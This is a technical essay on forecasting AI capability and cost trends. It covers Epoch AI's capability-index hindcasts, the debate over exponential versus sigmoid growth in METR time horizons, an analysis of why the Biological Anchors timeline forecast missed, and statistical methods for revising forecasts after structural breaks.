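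The method, called expanding-window cross-validation, amounts to a series of hindcasts:

1. Fit every curve to the earliest data, with at least four or five points for each curve.
2. Predict all the later results and record the errors.
3. Add one observation to the fitting data and repeat.

Epoch AI decided beforehand to use errors within six months as its main measure. It also prepared the data in four ways. One of these filled in daily values between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

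Three of the four measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon (in logarithms) and an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted these three best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact curve. Forecasters need to know the curve because a straight line and a hyperbola can be close for six months but far apart after three years.

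WeirdML, the coding benchmark used for some of the cost estimates discussed earlier, showed no acceleration, as a single line fitted the data best. Developers may not have trained models to work within its limits of five attempts and no outside tools. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

Like other hindcasts, this test relies on some hindsight. Epoch AI knew that reasoning models had changed the field when it gave them their own line. A forecaster in June 2024, when the ECI test begins, could not have included that line. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

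### The case for a slowdown

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models. They put the curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. This is weak evidence that the sigmoid will predict future models better, because both errors come from the data used to fit the curves. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and it was fitted to minimize errors in the time horizon itself, while METR's curve was fitted to minimize errors in its logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and present their curve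 as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

They also proposed an explanation in which a model's time horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each factor follows its own sigmoid. In this version, basic ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. They proved that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. On this view, steady exponential growth would need continuing breakthroughs.

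Later models count against an inflection in June 2025. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5, released two months after that date, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve with a June 2025 inflection would probably have a ceiling below about four and a half hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a time horizon above that, 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the dataset. That estimate is very uncertain, though, with an upper limit of over 20 hours.

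These measurements have become less reliable as models have improved, because METR struggles to find tasks that are hard enough. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, Joel Becker of METR says the group is "increasingly nervous" about its results, referring to the huge range for Claude Opus 4.6. A monitor based on time horizons is therefore least reliable for the newest models, where a break would appear first.

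The ECI is another check, since it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon. If time horizons followed the single sigmoid, that logarithm's growth rate would have halved by June 2025 and kept falling. Instead, the ECI record rose from 147.5 to 162.5 between June 2025 and June 2026, at about the same pace as the trend since September 2024.

The June 2026 date is harder to judge, because the two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July. The record has since risen much further, which makes a plateau in 2026 look unlikely. Supporters could add a third sigmoid for some newer breakthrough, but their explanation is testable only if they fix the number of sigmoids beforehand.

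### The record up to November 2026

Epoch AI found that the ECI record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It used scores from 1 September 2026 and published a 90% prediction interval for the next record at each date up to January 2027. These intervals make the trend one of the few in AI that can be fairly tested against later models.

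Progress looked slow over the summer, and in mid-August the record was still Fable 5's 162.5, two points below the trend line. Then *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

On 9 November, when Fable 5.2 came out, the trend line was at 167.9 and the interval ran from about 164.4 to 173.9. The new score is about six points, or five months of progress, above the line. It is so close to the upper bound that whether it counts as a miss depends on rounding. In a CUSUM that started at zero, with k at 0.5, the score would add about 1.1. That would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 1, which produces a false alarm about once in 11 observations, but not at a threshold of 2.

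GPT-6.2 Astra's score is not a fully independent confirmation. The index's scale may also have changed. The July scores of 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5 had become 161.6 and 162.5 by September, and Epoch AI changed the index's statistical model in November. A revision of two or three points equals about two months of progress. The November scores justify watching the next few records closely, but they do not establish a second break.

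METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives stronger evidence of a recent acceleration, but only at one company. It concludes that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

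Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump instead of a faster trend, and that the newer internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

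In Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. This rough comparison depends entirely on three models, but it agrees with the lower of the two estimates.

Part of that faster pace came from Anthropic catching up with the record. In September 2025, its best model was three points behind, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Over those months, Anthropic's best score rose by 15.6 points, while the record rose by 12.5. METR also warns, as Infobae reports, that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. An acceleration at Anthropic therefore doesn't mean that the whole frontier has sped up by the same amount,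 or that the price of a fixed capability is falling twice as fast.

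## Finding out why a forecast missed

A break test can show that a trend has changed, but not why. An analyst can learn more if the forecast multiplies several trends together, because each trend has its own data. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the errors add up in the same way:

log error of the forecast = sum of the log errors of its factors

If all the errors have the same sign, each factor's share of the sum shows how much of the miss it explains.

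The best-documented case in AI is a forecast of the date when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Biological Anchors, gave a median date of 2052. Most forecasters now expect such AI much sooner.

### The factors in Biological Anchors

The method has four steps:

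1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Reduce that amount each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
3. Estimate how much computation the biggest spender could afford each year, by dividing the money available by the price of computation.
4. Find the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

For the first step, Cotra made six guesses based on biology. One was that training would take as much computation as all animal brains have performed over the course of evolution. Three others were based on a model that would take about as much computation to run as a human brain. Cotra gave each guess a weight and left a 10% chance that none of them would work.

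The other steps need three trends. The table gives Cotra's assumptions, as Rohin Shah summarised them at the time, with each converted to a yearly factor.

| Factor | Cotra's assumption | Yearly improvement or growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years | 2.6-fold to 3.5-fold until 2025, then 1.4-fold |
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | 1.3-fold |
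| Algorithmic progress | Required computation halves every 2 to 3 years | 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold |

The first range starts from Cotra's guess that the most expensive run by 2020 had cost $2 million to $8 million. All three trends were also supposed to level off eventually.

### Which factor was wrong?

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. Two years later, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with newer estimates from Epoch AI. In February 2026, Scott Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

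Alexander's comparison uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to the newer estimates. Dividing the expected growth in effective compute by the expected gain from algorithms gives the expected growth in physical compute.

| | Expected yearly factor | Later estimate | Log error | Share of the miss |
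|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 24% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 76% |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 100% |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error. Alexander considers the forecasts of spending and chip prices close to correct. The rest of the error came mostly from training runs getting longer, which neither model had included.

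A log error doesn't show directly how much a factor matters for the date. For that, the analyst can correct one factor at a time and rerun the model. Alexander describes the distance from 2020's AI to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, or a factor of a trillion. At constant growth, crossing it would take:

| Correction | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
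|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both | 10.8-fold | 12 |

Correcting the algorithmic factor alone removes nine of the ten years. (Cotra's own date was later than any of these because spending growth slows after 2025 in the model.)

The comparison is imperfect because Cotra's assumptions imply different growth rates for different periods. Effective compute would grow about 4.4-fold to 6.5-fold a year until 2025 and about 2.5-fold a year afterward. In the first period, physical compute would grow 3.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year. The later estimate of 3.6-fold is within that range, so on this reading the algorithmic factor explains the whole shortfall.

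The newer figures are also partly forecasts, since Crox's numbers from Epoch AI include projections of what AI companies plan to do. Using Epoch AI's more recent estimate that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year would raise physical compute's share of the miss from 24% to about 41%.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with the newer numbers. But Crox had also changed a second input, the share of AI research that existing systems could already automate. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the model's date only from about 2040 to late 2034. Testing each factor separately should prevent the mistake of crediting the whole change to growth rates.

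### One study of image recognition

Cotra warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a single study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured how much computation it took to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Hernandez and Brown retrained later open-source models only until each one matched AlexNet on the ImageNet test, and counted the operations.

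By 2019, the most efficient model needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. The trend line is based on six data points. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* calculates that Moore's law would have cut costs 11-fold over the same period.

Cotra then slowed this rate down, which made the forecast worse. She reasoned that researchers make fast progress on a narrow task with a clear score because they can work on that score directly. They couldn't do that for transformative AI, which might also require progress on several separate problems at once. Her concern was reasonable, and OpenAI had itself limited its conclusion to tasks that had attracted a lot of recent investment. On a log scale, about 30% of the error in the algorithmic factor came from her adjustment and the other 70% from the study's 1.7-fold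 rate.

The study's result could still have been right for its own task. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy had become an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the large gains on it. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard targets. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* similarly criticizes the result for depending on the exact benchmark and threshold.

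Epoch AI estimated a halving every nine months for ImageNet, or 2.5-fold progress a year. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found, so the two studies don't clearly disagree. If Cotra had used the whole interval instead of one number, the model would have allowed for up to eightfold progress a year.

Another possible explanation is that algorithmic progress sped up after 2020 and the study was right when it came out. Dario Amodei, who led the team behind the study and now runs Anthropic, seems to believe this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes him as estimating progress at about 1.68-fold a year in 2020 and perhaps fourfold a year in 2025.

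The available evidence points more toward a wrong choice of task than toward a later acceleration. Epoch AI's estimate for language models, a halving every 8.4 months, covers 2012 to 2023, so most of its period overlaps with the ImageNet study. However, that estimate assumes a constant rate, so progress could still have been slow at first and faster later.

### When errors cancel

Cotra's errors were easy to notice because they were mostly in the same direction. If another forecaster in 2020 had also expected 1.3-fold algorithmic progress a year, but 8.3-fold growth in physical compute, their forecast for effective compute would have been 10.8-fold a year, almost exactly the later estimate. Both factors would have been badly wrong, but the errors would have cancelled out, so anyone who scored only the total would have missed them.

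The problem would appear once conditions changed. If a chip shortage cut the growth of physical compute to twofold a year, and the forecaster correctly updated that factor, the new forecast would be 2.6-fold. The actual figure, with algorithmic progress at threefold, would be sixfold.

To catch this, the analyst can add up the factors' log errors twice, once with their signs and once without. In this example, the first sum is zero and the second is about 1.7. A large difference between the two sums means the forecast was right by luck.

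Something similar may have happened in Biological Anchors. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest guesses about the required computation roughly cancel, so using only the most plausible guess barely changes the forecast date. He is unsure whether averaging worked as intended or Cotra was lucky. A factor test can't settle this, because nobody will know the required computation until transformative AI exists.

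Factors can also overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that buys more chips, which then spend more time waiting for each other, so the share of their capacity in use drops from 60% to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company might call this a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms. But an outsider who estimates physical compute by multiplying the number of chips by their usual utilization has already included that gain, so adding it under algorithms would count it twice.

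### Was the method at fault?

Some critics thought the forecasting method itself was flawed, not just one of its numbers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that we can learn little from biological comparisons about how much computation AI needs. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent.

Alexander replies that no such shift has happened, since AI has mostly improved along measurable trends. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the hardest development for him to explain. He regards it as too small to account for the miss, but Epoch AI found in its tests that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. A forecaster could include this faster improvement in the algorithmic factor afterward, but Cotra's model did not predict it.

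The blogger Nostalgebraist made the narrower criticism that an elaborate model can depend almost entirely on one or two inputs. He thought the crucial input was Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. He misjudged which input mattered most, but he was right that a long report had given little attention to an important one.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, from 2022, points out that Cotra gave a wide range for the required computation but only single values for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, so the final range of dates left out uncertainty about those three. This criticism holds up best. In the simplified calculation above, a range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold for algorithmic progress would have moved the date by nine years. Without such a range, the published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as most forecasters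 now expect. The comment also called Cotra's forecast of chip prices too optimistic, but so far the forecast looks slightly pessimistic, since performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

The corrected model's date of 2030 is only weak evidence for the method. Alexander compares it with what forecasters currently believe, not with an event that has happened, and people who know what answer they expect can easily find an input that produces it. A fairer test would be to freeze the corrected model and use it to predict something that others can check within a year or two, such as the training compute needed to match a current AI model's score.

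### How fast did algorithms really improve?

Analysts can only infer the threefold figure for algorithmic progress, though we have treated it as a fact in the diagnosis so far. A forecast can therefore appear to miss because the later estimate is wrong.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers, Epoch AI | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
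| Models' time horizons | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 across model families |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ordinary regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |

Every row except the first comes from Epoch AI's list comparing published estimates. Epoch AI's tenfold best guess and Scher's 20-fold forecast are inside every range except the first. Cotra's 1.3-fold figure is below every range in the table, so it seems safe to conclude that she was too low, but the size of her error is much less certain.

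Statistical assumptions account for part of the spread. For example, the person who wrote Epoch AI's list had assumed in an earlier paper that every company has equally good algorithms and data at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

A more basic problem is that some gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and other researchers, compared an older network, the LSTM, with a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Because the advantage grows with scale, a company that adopts the Transformer once and then only builds bigger models will appear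 to make algorithmic progress every year.

Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the paper's experiments imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year, almost all of it from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale together gave only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. These figures are shaky because none of the experiments went beyond 10¹⁸ operations, so reaching 10²³ means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

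If the result is roughly right, physical compute and algorithmic progress are not independent, which undermines treating the forecast as a simple product of factors. Part of the apparent error in Cotra's algorithmic factor would then come from faster growth in compute, and algorithmic progress would slow down if companies stopped scaling up.

Apart from those two changes, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits better learning algorithms with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, which is almost exactly what Cotra predicted. It attributes the rest of the measured progress to better training data and to engineering that suits particular chips. Cotra wrote about improving "architectures and learning algorithms", so her forecast was arguably right by that narrow definition. But her model uses the total fall in required computation, whatever the cause, and that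 includes the fall due to better data.

The same post tests its account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, almost 600 times less. The post splits this reduction into a 6-fold gain from hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. These factors multiply to exactly 600, but only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. The other three are guesses that fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible.

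### Pooling the estimates

In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The first gets half the weight and measures the fall in the computation needed to run a model at a given score. The other three concern training and get a sixth each. The rates are in natural logarithms per year so that they can be averaged.

| Source | Rate | Yearly factor | Weight |
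|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of running open models | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Training language models | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Training image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |
| Pooled estimate | 0.92 | 2.5 | |

The pooled 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02, or 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Algorithmic progress would explain about a third of the miss in effective compute at the bottom of that range and 87% at the top.

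Even this range is probably too narrow. Tadepalli sets its width by averaging the uncertainty each source reports, which ignores how much the sources disagree. As a result, the range excludes the fourth source's estimate. Leaving that source out would raise the central figure to about 3-fold.

The pool also uses the original confidence interval for language models, 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Epoch AI reports that updated data widened that interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Putting the wider interval into Tadepalli's formula widens the pooled range to between 1.4-fold and 12-fold.

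Averaging makes the most sense when the sources measure the same thing, but some of these measure running models and others measure training them. A company can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. Tadepalli wants the efficiency of running models and uses the training figures only as a check. A test of Cotra's forecast needs training efficiency instead, so the source with half the weight is the least relevant one. The training estimates for language models and image classifiers would suit the test better, and both are between 2.5-fold and 3-fold.

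### Splitting a fall in prices

The price of running a model adds another complication, because it depends on the market as well as on technology:

price of reaching a score = operations needed × hardware cost per operation × markup

*The Price of Progress* uses this idea to break down the fall in AI prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues assume that competition keeps the price of open models close to cost, because anyone can run them. If prices fall faster across all models, open and closed, than across open models alone, they attribute the difference to shrinking markups. They then divide the trend for open models by the improvement in hardware and call what remains algorithmic progress. The table applies this method to the models with the best combinations of price and score.

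| Component | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME practice problems (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2-fold (9%) | 2.5-fold (37%) |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold (21%) | 1.4-fold (15%) |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold (70%) | 3.3-fold (48%) |
| Whole yearly fall | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The percentages are shares on a log scale. The algorithmic component is almost the same on both tests, which is encouraging, although its 90% intervals are wide, at 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. The competition component more than doubles from one test to the other. A company's markup doesn't depend on the test, so such a large difference suggests that this component includes something besides markups. Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics.

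The choice of models matters even more. With all open models included, instead of just those with the best combinations of price and score, the algorithmic component for science drops to 0.85-fold, which taken literally would mean that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers often build models for other goals, such as speed, so the models with the best prices better show what is possible. That is a fair reason to prefer the smaller sample, but the threefold figure therefore describes the best available models, not the whole market.

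The hardware component has a small inconsistency. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43, which is correct if the cost of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year. But the title of their source refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3. The algorithmic component for science is 3.5-fold with 1.3 and 3.1-fold with Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49. In this period, an error in the hardware trend hardly affects the conclusion.

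Algorithmic progress is whatever remains after accounting for the other two components, so it includes the effect of anything the assumptions leave out. If companies that host open models accepted lower profits over time, the calculation would count the savings as better algorithms. It also counts gains from distillation, which is the main reason that running a model at a fixed quality has become cheaper, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Customers do save money this way, but the saving depends on someone first paying to train the larger teacher model.

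### Higher GPU and memory prices in 2026

In 2026, it became more expensive to rent GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and to buy the memory they use. Whether a forecast of cheaper hardware was wrong depends on whether it was about the chips' efficiency, their purchase price or their rent.

A forecast of **hardware efficiency** predicts how much computation a chip can do, for example per second or per unit of electricity. Higher GPU rents don't show that the forecast was wrong. A GPU bought in 2024 still performs as many operations per second as it did then, so if its rent goes up, market conditions must be the cause.

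New chips also kept improving. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. The combined computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful than in the previous quarter. This increase came from a shift toward more powerful models. The figures are for one supplier over one quarter and don't cover what the chips cost.

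A forecast of the **purchase price** per unit of computation is more exposed to memory prices, because the buyer pays for the memory. Suppose that memory makes up a quarter of a chip's price and that performance per dollar would otherwise improve 1.49-fold in a year. If the price of memory doubles, the whole chip costs 25% more. The price per unit of computation then falls by 16% instead of 33%, so a forecast that assumed stable memory prices would be too optimistic. Memory prices would have to almost triple to cancel the improvement.

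A rise in rents directly tests only a forecast of the **rental price**. Rent has to cover the cost of the chip and its running costs, but scarcity can push it much higher. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000, lasts four years and is rented 70% of the time. The owner needs about $1.22 per rented hour to recover the purchase price, plus perhaps 50 cents for electricity and hosting. If customers competing for scarce chips push the rent from $2.00 to $2.60 an hour, the owner's hourly profit roughly triples, from about 28 to 88 cents, although neither the chip nor its costs have changed.

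Chip rents rose in 2026, so anyone who predicted a fall got the direction wrong, but the rise may still be within the forecast's interval. If the central forecast was a fall of a third and the yearly volatility was 0.3, a 90% interval would run from a 59% fall to a 10% rise, even if the trend were known exactly. That interval would include a 5% rise but not a 20% rise. The forecast also needs to have specified the chip and the length of the contract, since the rent for a single hour can jump while customers with long contracts keep paying the old rate.

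Higher rents can also mislead analysts about why other forecasts missed. Suppose an analyst repeats the calculation from *The Price of Progress* for a year in which rents rise 30% and the price of reaching a score with an open model falls 2.5-fold. If the analyst still assumes that hardware gets 1.43 times cheaper, algorithms appear to have improved only 1.75-fold, which looks like a sharp slowdown from threefold. But if the companies hosting the model paid the higher rents, algorithms must have improved 3.25-fold.

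## Revising the forecast after a break

After a break, an analyst usually has many observations of the old trend and only a few of the new one. Refitting the curve to the new data alone removes the influence of the old trend, but a few noisy points may give a poor estimate of the new trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how poor a forecast can be when it relies on only the first few scores after a break. By the end of 2024, reasoning models had set two records about three months apart, o1-mini's 136.6 and o1's 142.7. A line through those two scores rises by 23 points a year, while Epoch AI now puts the rate at 14, based on 13 records. The actual record in June 2026 was 162.5. Extending the two-point line to that date would have given a forecast of about 177, keeping the old rate of 6 points a year from o1 onward would have given about 152, and averaging the two rates would have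 given 164. The accuracy of the averaged forecast is partly luck, but there are good reasons to mix old and new data.

### When old data still help

Suppose the log price changed by an average of μ per period before the break and μ + δ after it. The analyst has n changes from before the break and v from after it, each with noise σ, and wants to estimate the new average.

The average of the new changes alone has no bias, and its expected squared error is σ²/v. The average of all the changes has less noise, but the old data pull it away from the new rate by nδ/(n + v). Its expected squared error is

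σ²/(n + v) + (nδ/(n + v))²

Pooling is better when this is less than σ²/v, which simplifies to

**δ² < σ²(1/n + 1/v)**

For half-yearly prices with n = 8, v = 3 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25 × (1/8 + 1/3) = 0.115, so pooling is better unless the pace changed by more than about 0.34 log units per half-year. This equals 0.68 log units a year, or roughly a factor of two. If the price had been falling fivefold a year, the analyst should keep all the data as long as the new rate is between about 2.5-fold and 10-fold a year. With eight new changes instead of three, the threshold drops to a factor of about 1.6.

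The right-hand side of the rule equals the squared standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. Pooling therefore stops helping once the true change exceeds one standard error, but the observed difference must be at least about two standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. So a break can be large enough that including the old data makes the estimate less accurate, yet too small for a test to detect reliably.

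The rule assumes that the changes are independent and equally noisy before and after the break. It also assumes that the analyst knows the break's date, that the break is the only one so far and that none will follow. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derive the same trade-off for regressions in general. They show that old data are more useful when the break is small, when new observations are few, and when the new data are noisier than the old.

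### When the size of the break is unknown

The rule depends on the true shift, δ, but the analyst sees only the difference between two noisy averages. Even if nothing has changed, that difference will exceed one standard error about a third of the time, so an analyst who applies the rule to the observed difference will discard good data too often.

On average, noise adds σ²(1/n + 1/v) to the squared difference. Subtracting this amount doubles the threshold for the observed squared difference. In the example, the analyst would then drop the old data only if the two rates differed by more than a factor of 2.6 a year. If nothing had changed, the analyst would still drop the old data about 16% of the time, and more often after searching for the break date that gave the largest difference.

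*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies a similar test, comparing estimates from a long and a short window and dropping the older data if the estimates differ by more than a threshold. Its worked example has 250 observations on each side of the break, so both averages are precise. Three observations of an AI price are a much weaker basis for deciding whether to drop older data.

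Pesaran and Timmermann found that errors in estimating the date of a break can cancel the benefit of a rule for choosing how much data from before the break to keep. In simulated samples of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, the average estimated date was the 62nd. When they used the estimated date and size of the break to apply the rule, the forecasts were usually slightly worse than those based only on data after the estimated break. The rule is therefore most useful for showing when older data might help, and is less reliable as an automatic procedure.

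### Weighting and averaging

An analyst doesn't have to choose between keeping all the old data and dropping them. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the best weights for a single break. Every observation before the break gets the same weight, and every observation after it gets a larger one. In the notation above, the total weight on the old data should be

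n/(n + v) × 1/(1 + (δ²/σ²) · nv/(n + v))

With no break, the eight old changes in the example get 73% of the weight, which is their share of the data. They should get 36% if the yearly fall sped up from fivefold to tenfold, and 11% if it sped up to 25-fold. Calculating these weights requires knowing δ, so they are a benchmark rather than a practical method.

Two common methods need neither the size nor the date of the break:

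- **Exponential smoothing** multiplies the weight by a constant, such as 0.8, for each step back in time. With 11 changes, the latest three would get 53% of the weight, compared with 27% in a simple average. This suits a trend that keeps drifting better than one that changes suddenly.
- **Averaging over windows** estimates the trend from the last three changes, the last four and so on up to all 11, then averages the nine estimates. The latest three changes get 51% of the weight and the oldest gets 1%.

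The table shows each method's root mean square error in the example, converted from logarithms. A value of 1.78 means that the estimated yearly factor is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.78.

| Method | No change | 5-fold to 10-fold | 5-fold to 25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| All data | 1.35 | 1.80 | 3.35 |
| Average over windows | 1.43 | 1.64 | 2.39 |
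| Best weights, with the break known | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.72 |

Averaging over windows comes close to the benchmark when the pace doubles, and makes forecasts only slightly worse when the pace doesn't change. It does badly after a very large break, but such breaks are the easiest to detect. The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because its shortest window happens to match the number of new changes.

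Results from economics are similar. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, averaging over windows did particularly well after small breaks, while estimating the break date first did better after large ones. When Pesaran and colleagues forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries, forecasts that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, while exponential smoothing and weights that allowed for an uncertain date did well. *Robust Forecast Methods and Monitoring during Structural Change* compares several methods on simulated data and on many British and American economic series. No method was always best, and monitoring for a break before choosing a method brought only small gains.

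Averaging over windows is a sensible default for a short AI price series. The analyst can instead use only the data from after the break if the break is very large or its date is well documented, as when a provider changes how it charges.

### Shifts in level

All these methods estimate the rate of decline, but a break may have changed only the level. A regression line then keeps predicting that the price will return to the old path. Economists fix this with an intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast.

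Suppose a regression predicts that a capability costing $1 today will cost 20 cents in one year and 4 cents in two. After one year it actually costs 50 cents, a log error of 0.92. The table gives the price after two years under three explanations for the error, leaving out noise.

| Explanation | Price after 2 years | Log error of the old line |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary outlier | 4 cents | 0 |
| Level shift | 10 cents | 0.92 |
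| New slope (price halves each year) | 25 cents | 1.83 |

An intercept correction gives 10 cents, which is right for the level shift, too high for the outlier and too low for the new slope. The random-walk forecast also gives 10 cents, because it always starts from the latest price and so has the correction built in.

Forecasters used intercept corrections, which some called "con adjustments", for decades before they had a good theory of why the corrections worked. Clements and Hendry (1996) helped to provide that theory in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*. They showed that models of changes can forecast better than models of levels after some breaks, and that intercept corrections can narrow the gap.

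The last column of the table suggests how to tell the three explanations apart. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, add a correction after the first large error and wait for the next one. If the errors have the same sign and keep growing, the slope has probably changed, and the forecaster replaces the corrections with a new trend. In a hindcast of British inflation after 2021, this method found several trend changes, each after one or two large errors. One set of forecasts followed inflation for 16 months, including its peak.

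A new slope in AI prices is unlikely to be detectable that quickly. In Castle and colleagues' simulations, the first error was significant more than 90% of the time if the slope had changed by at least four times the noise. If the price in the earlier example went from falling fivefold a year to falling tenfold, the half-yearly slope would change by only 0.7 times the noise. A random walk can also produce a run of growing errors without any break.

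### Allowing for the next break

A series that has broken once can break again, but an interval fitted only to data since the last break leaves out that possibility. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break occurs in the forecast period, and note that without that assumption the forecaster would need to consider what the trend might become.

A simple allowance uses two numbers, the chance p of a break in each period and the typical size D of the change in the rate. An early break has more time to affect the price than a late one. If increases and decreases in the rate are equally likely, possible breaks over τ periods add this much to the error variance:

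extra variance = p · D² · (1² + 2² + … + τ²)

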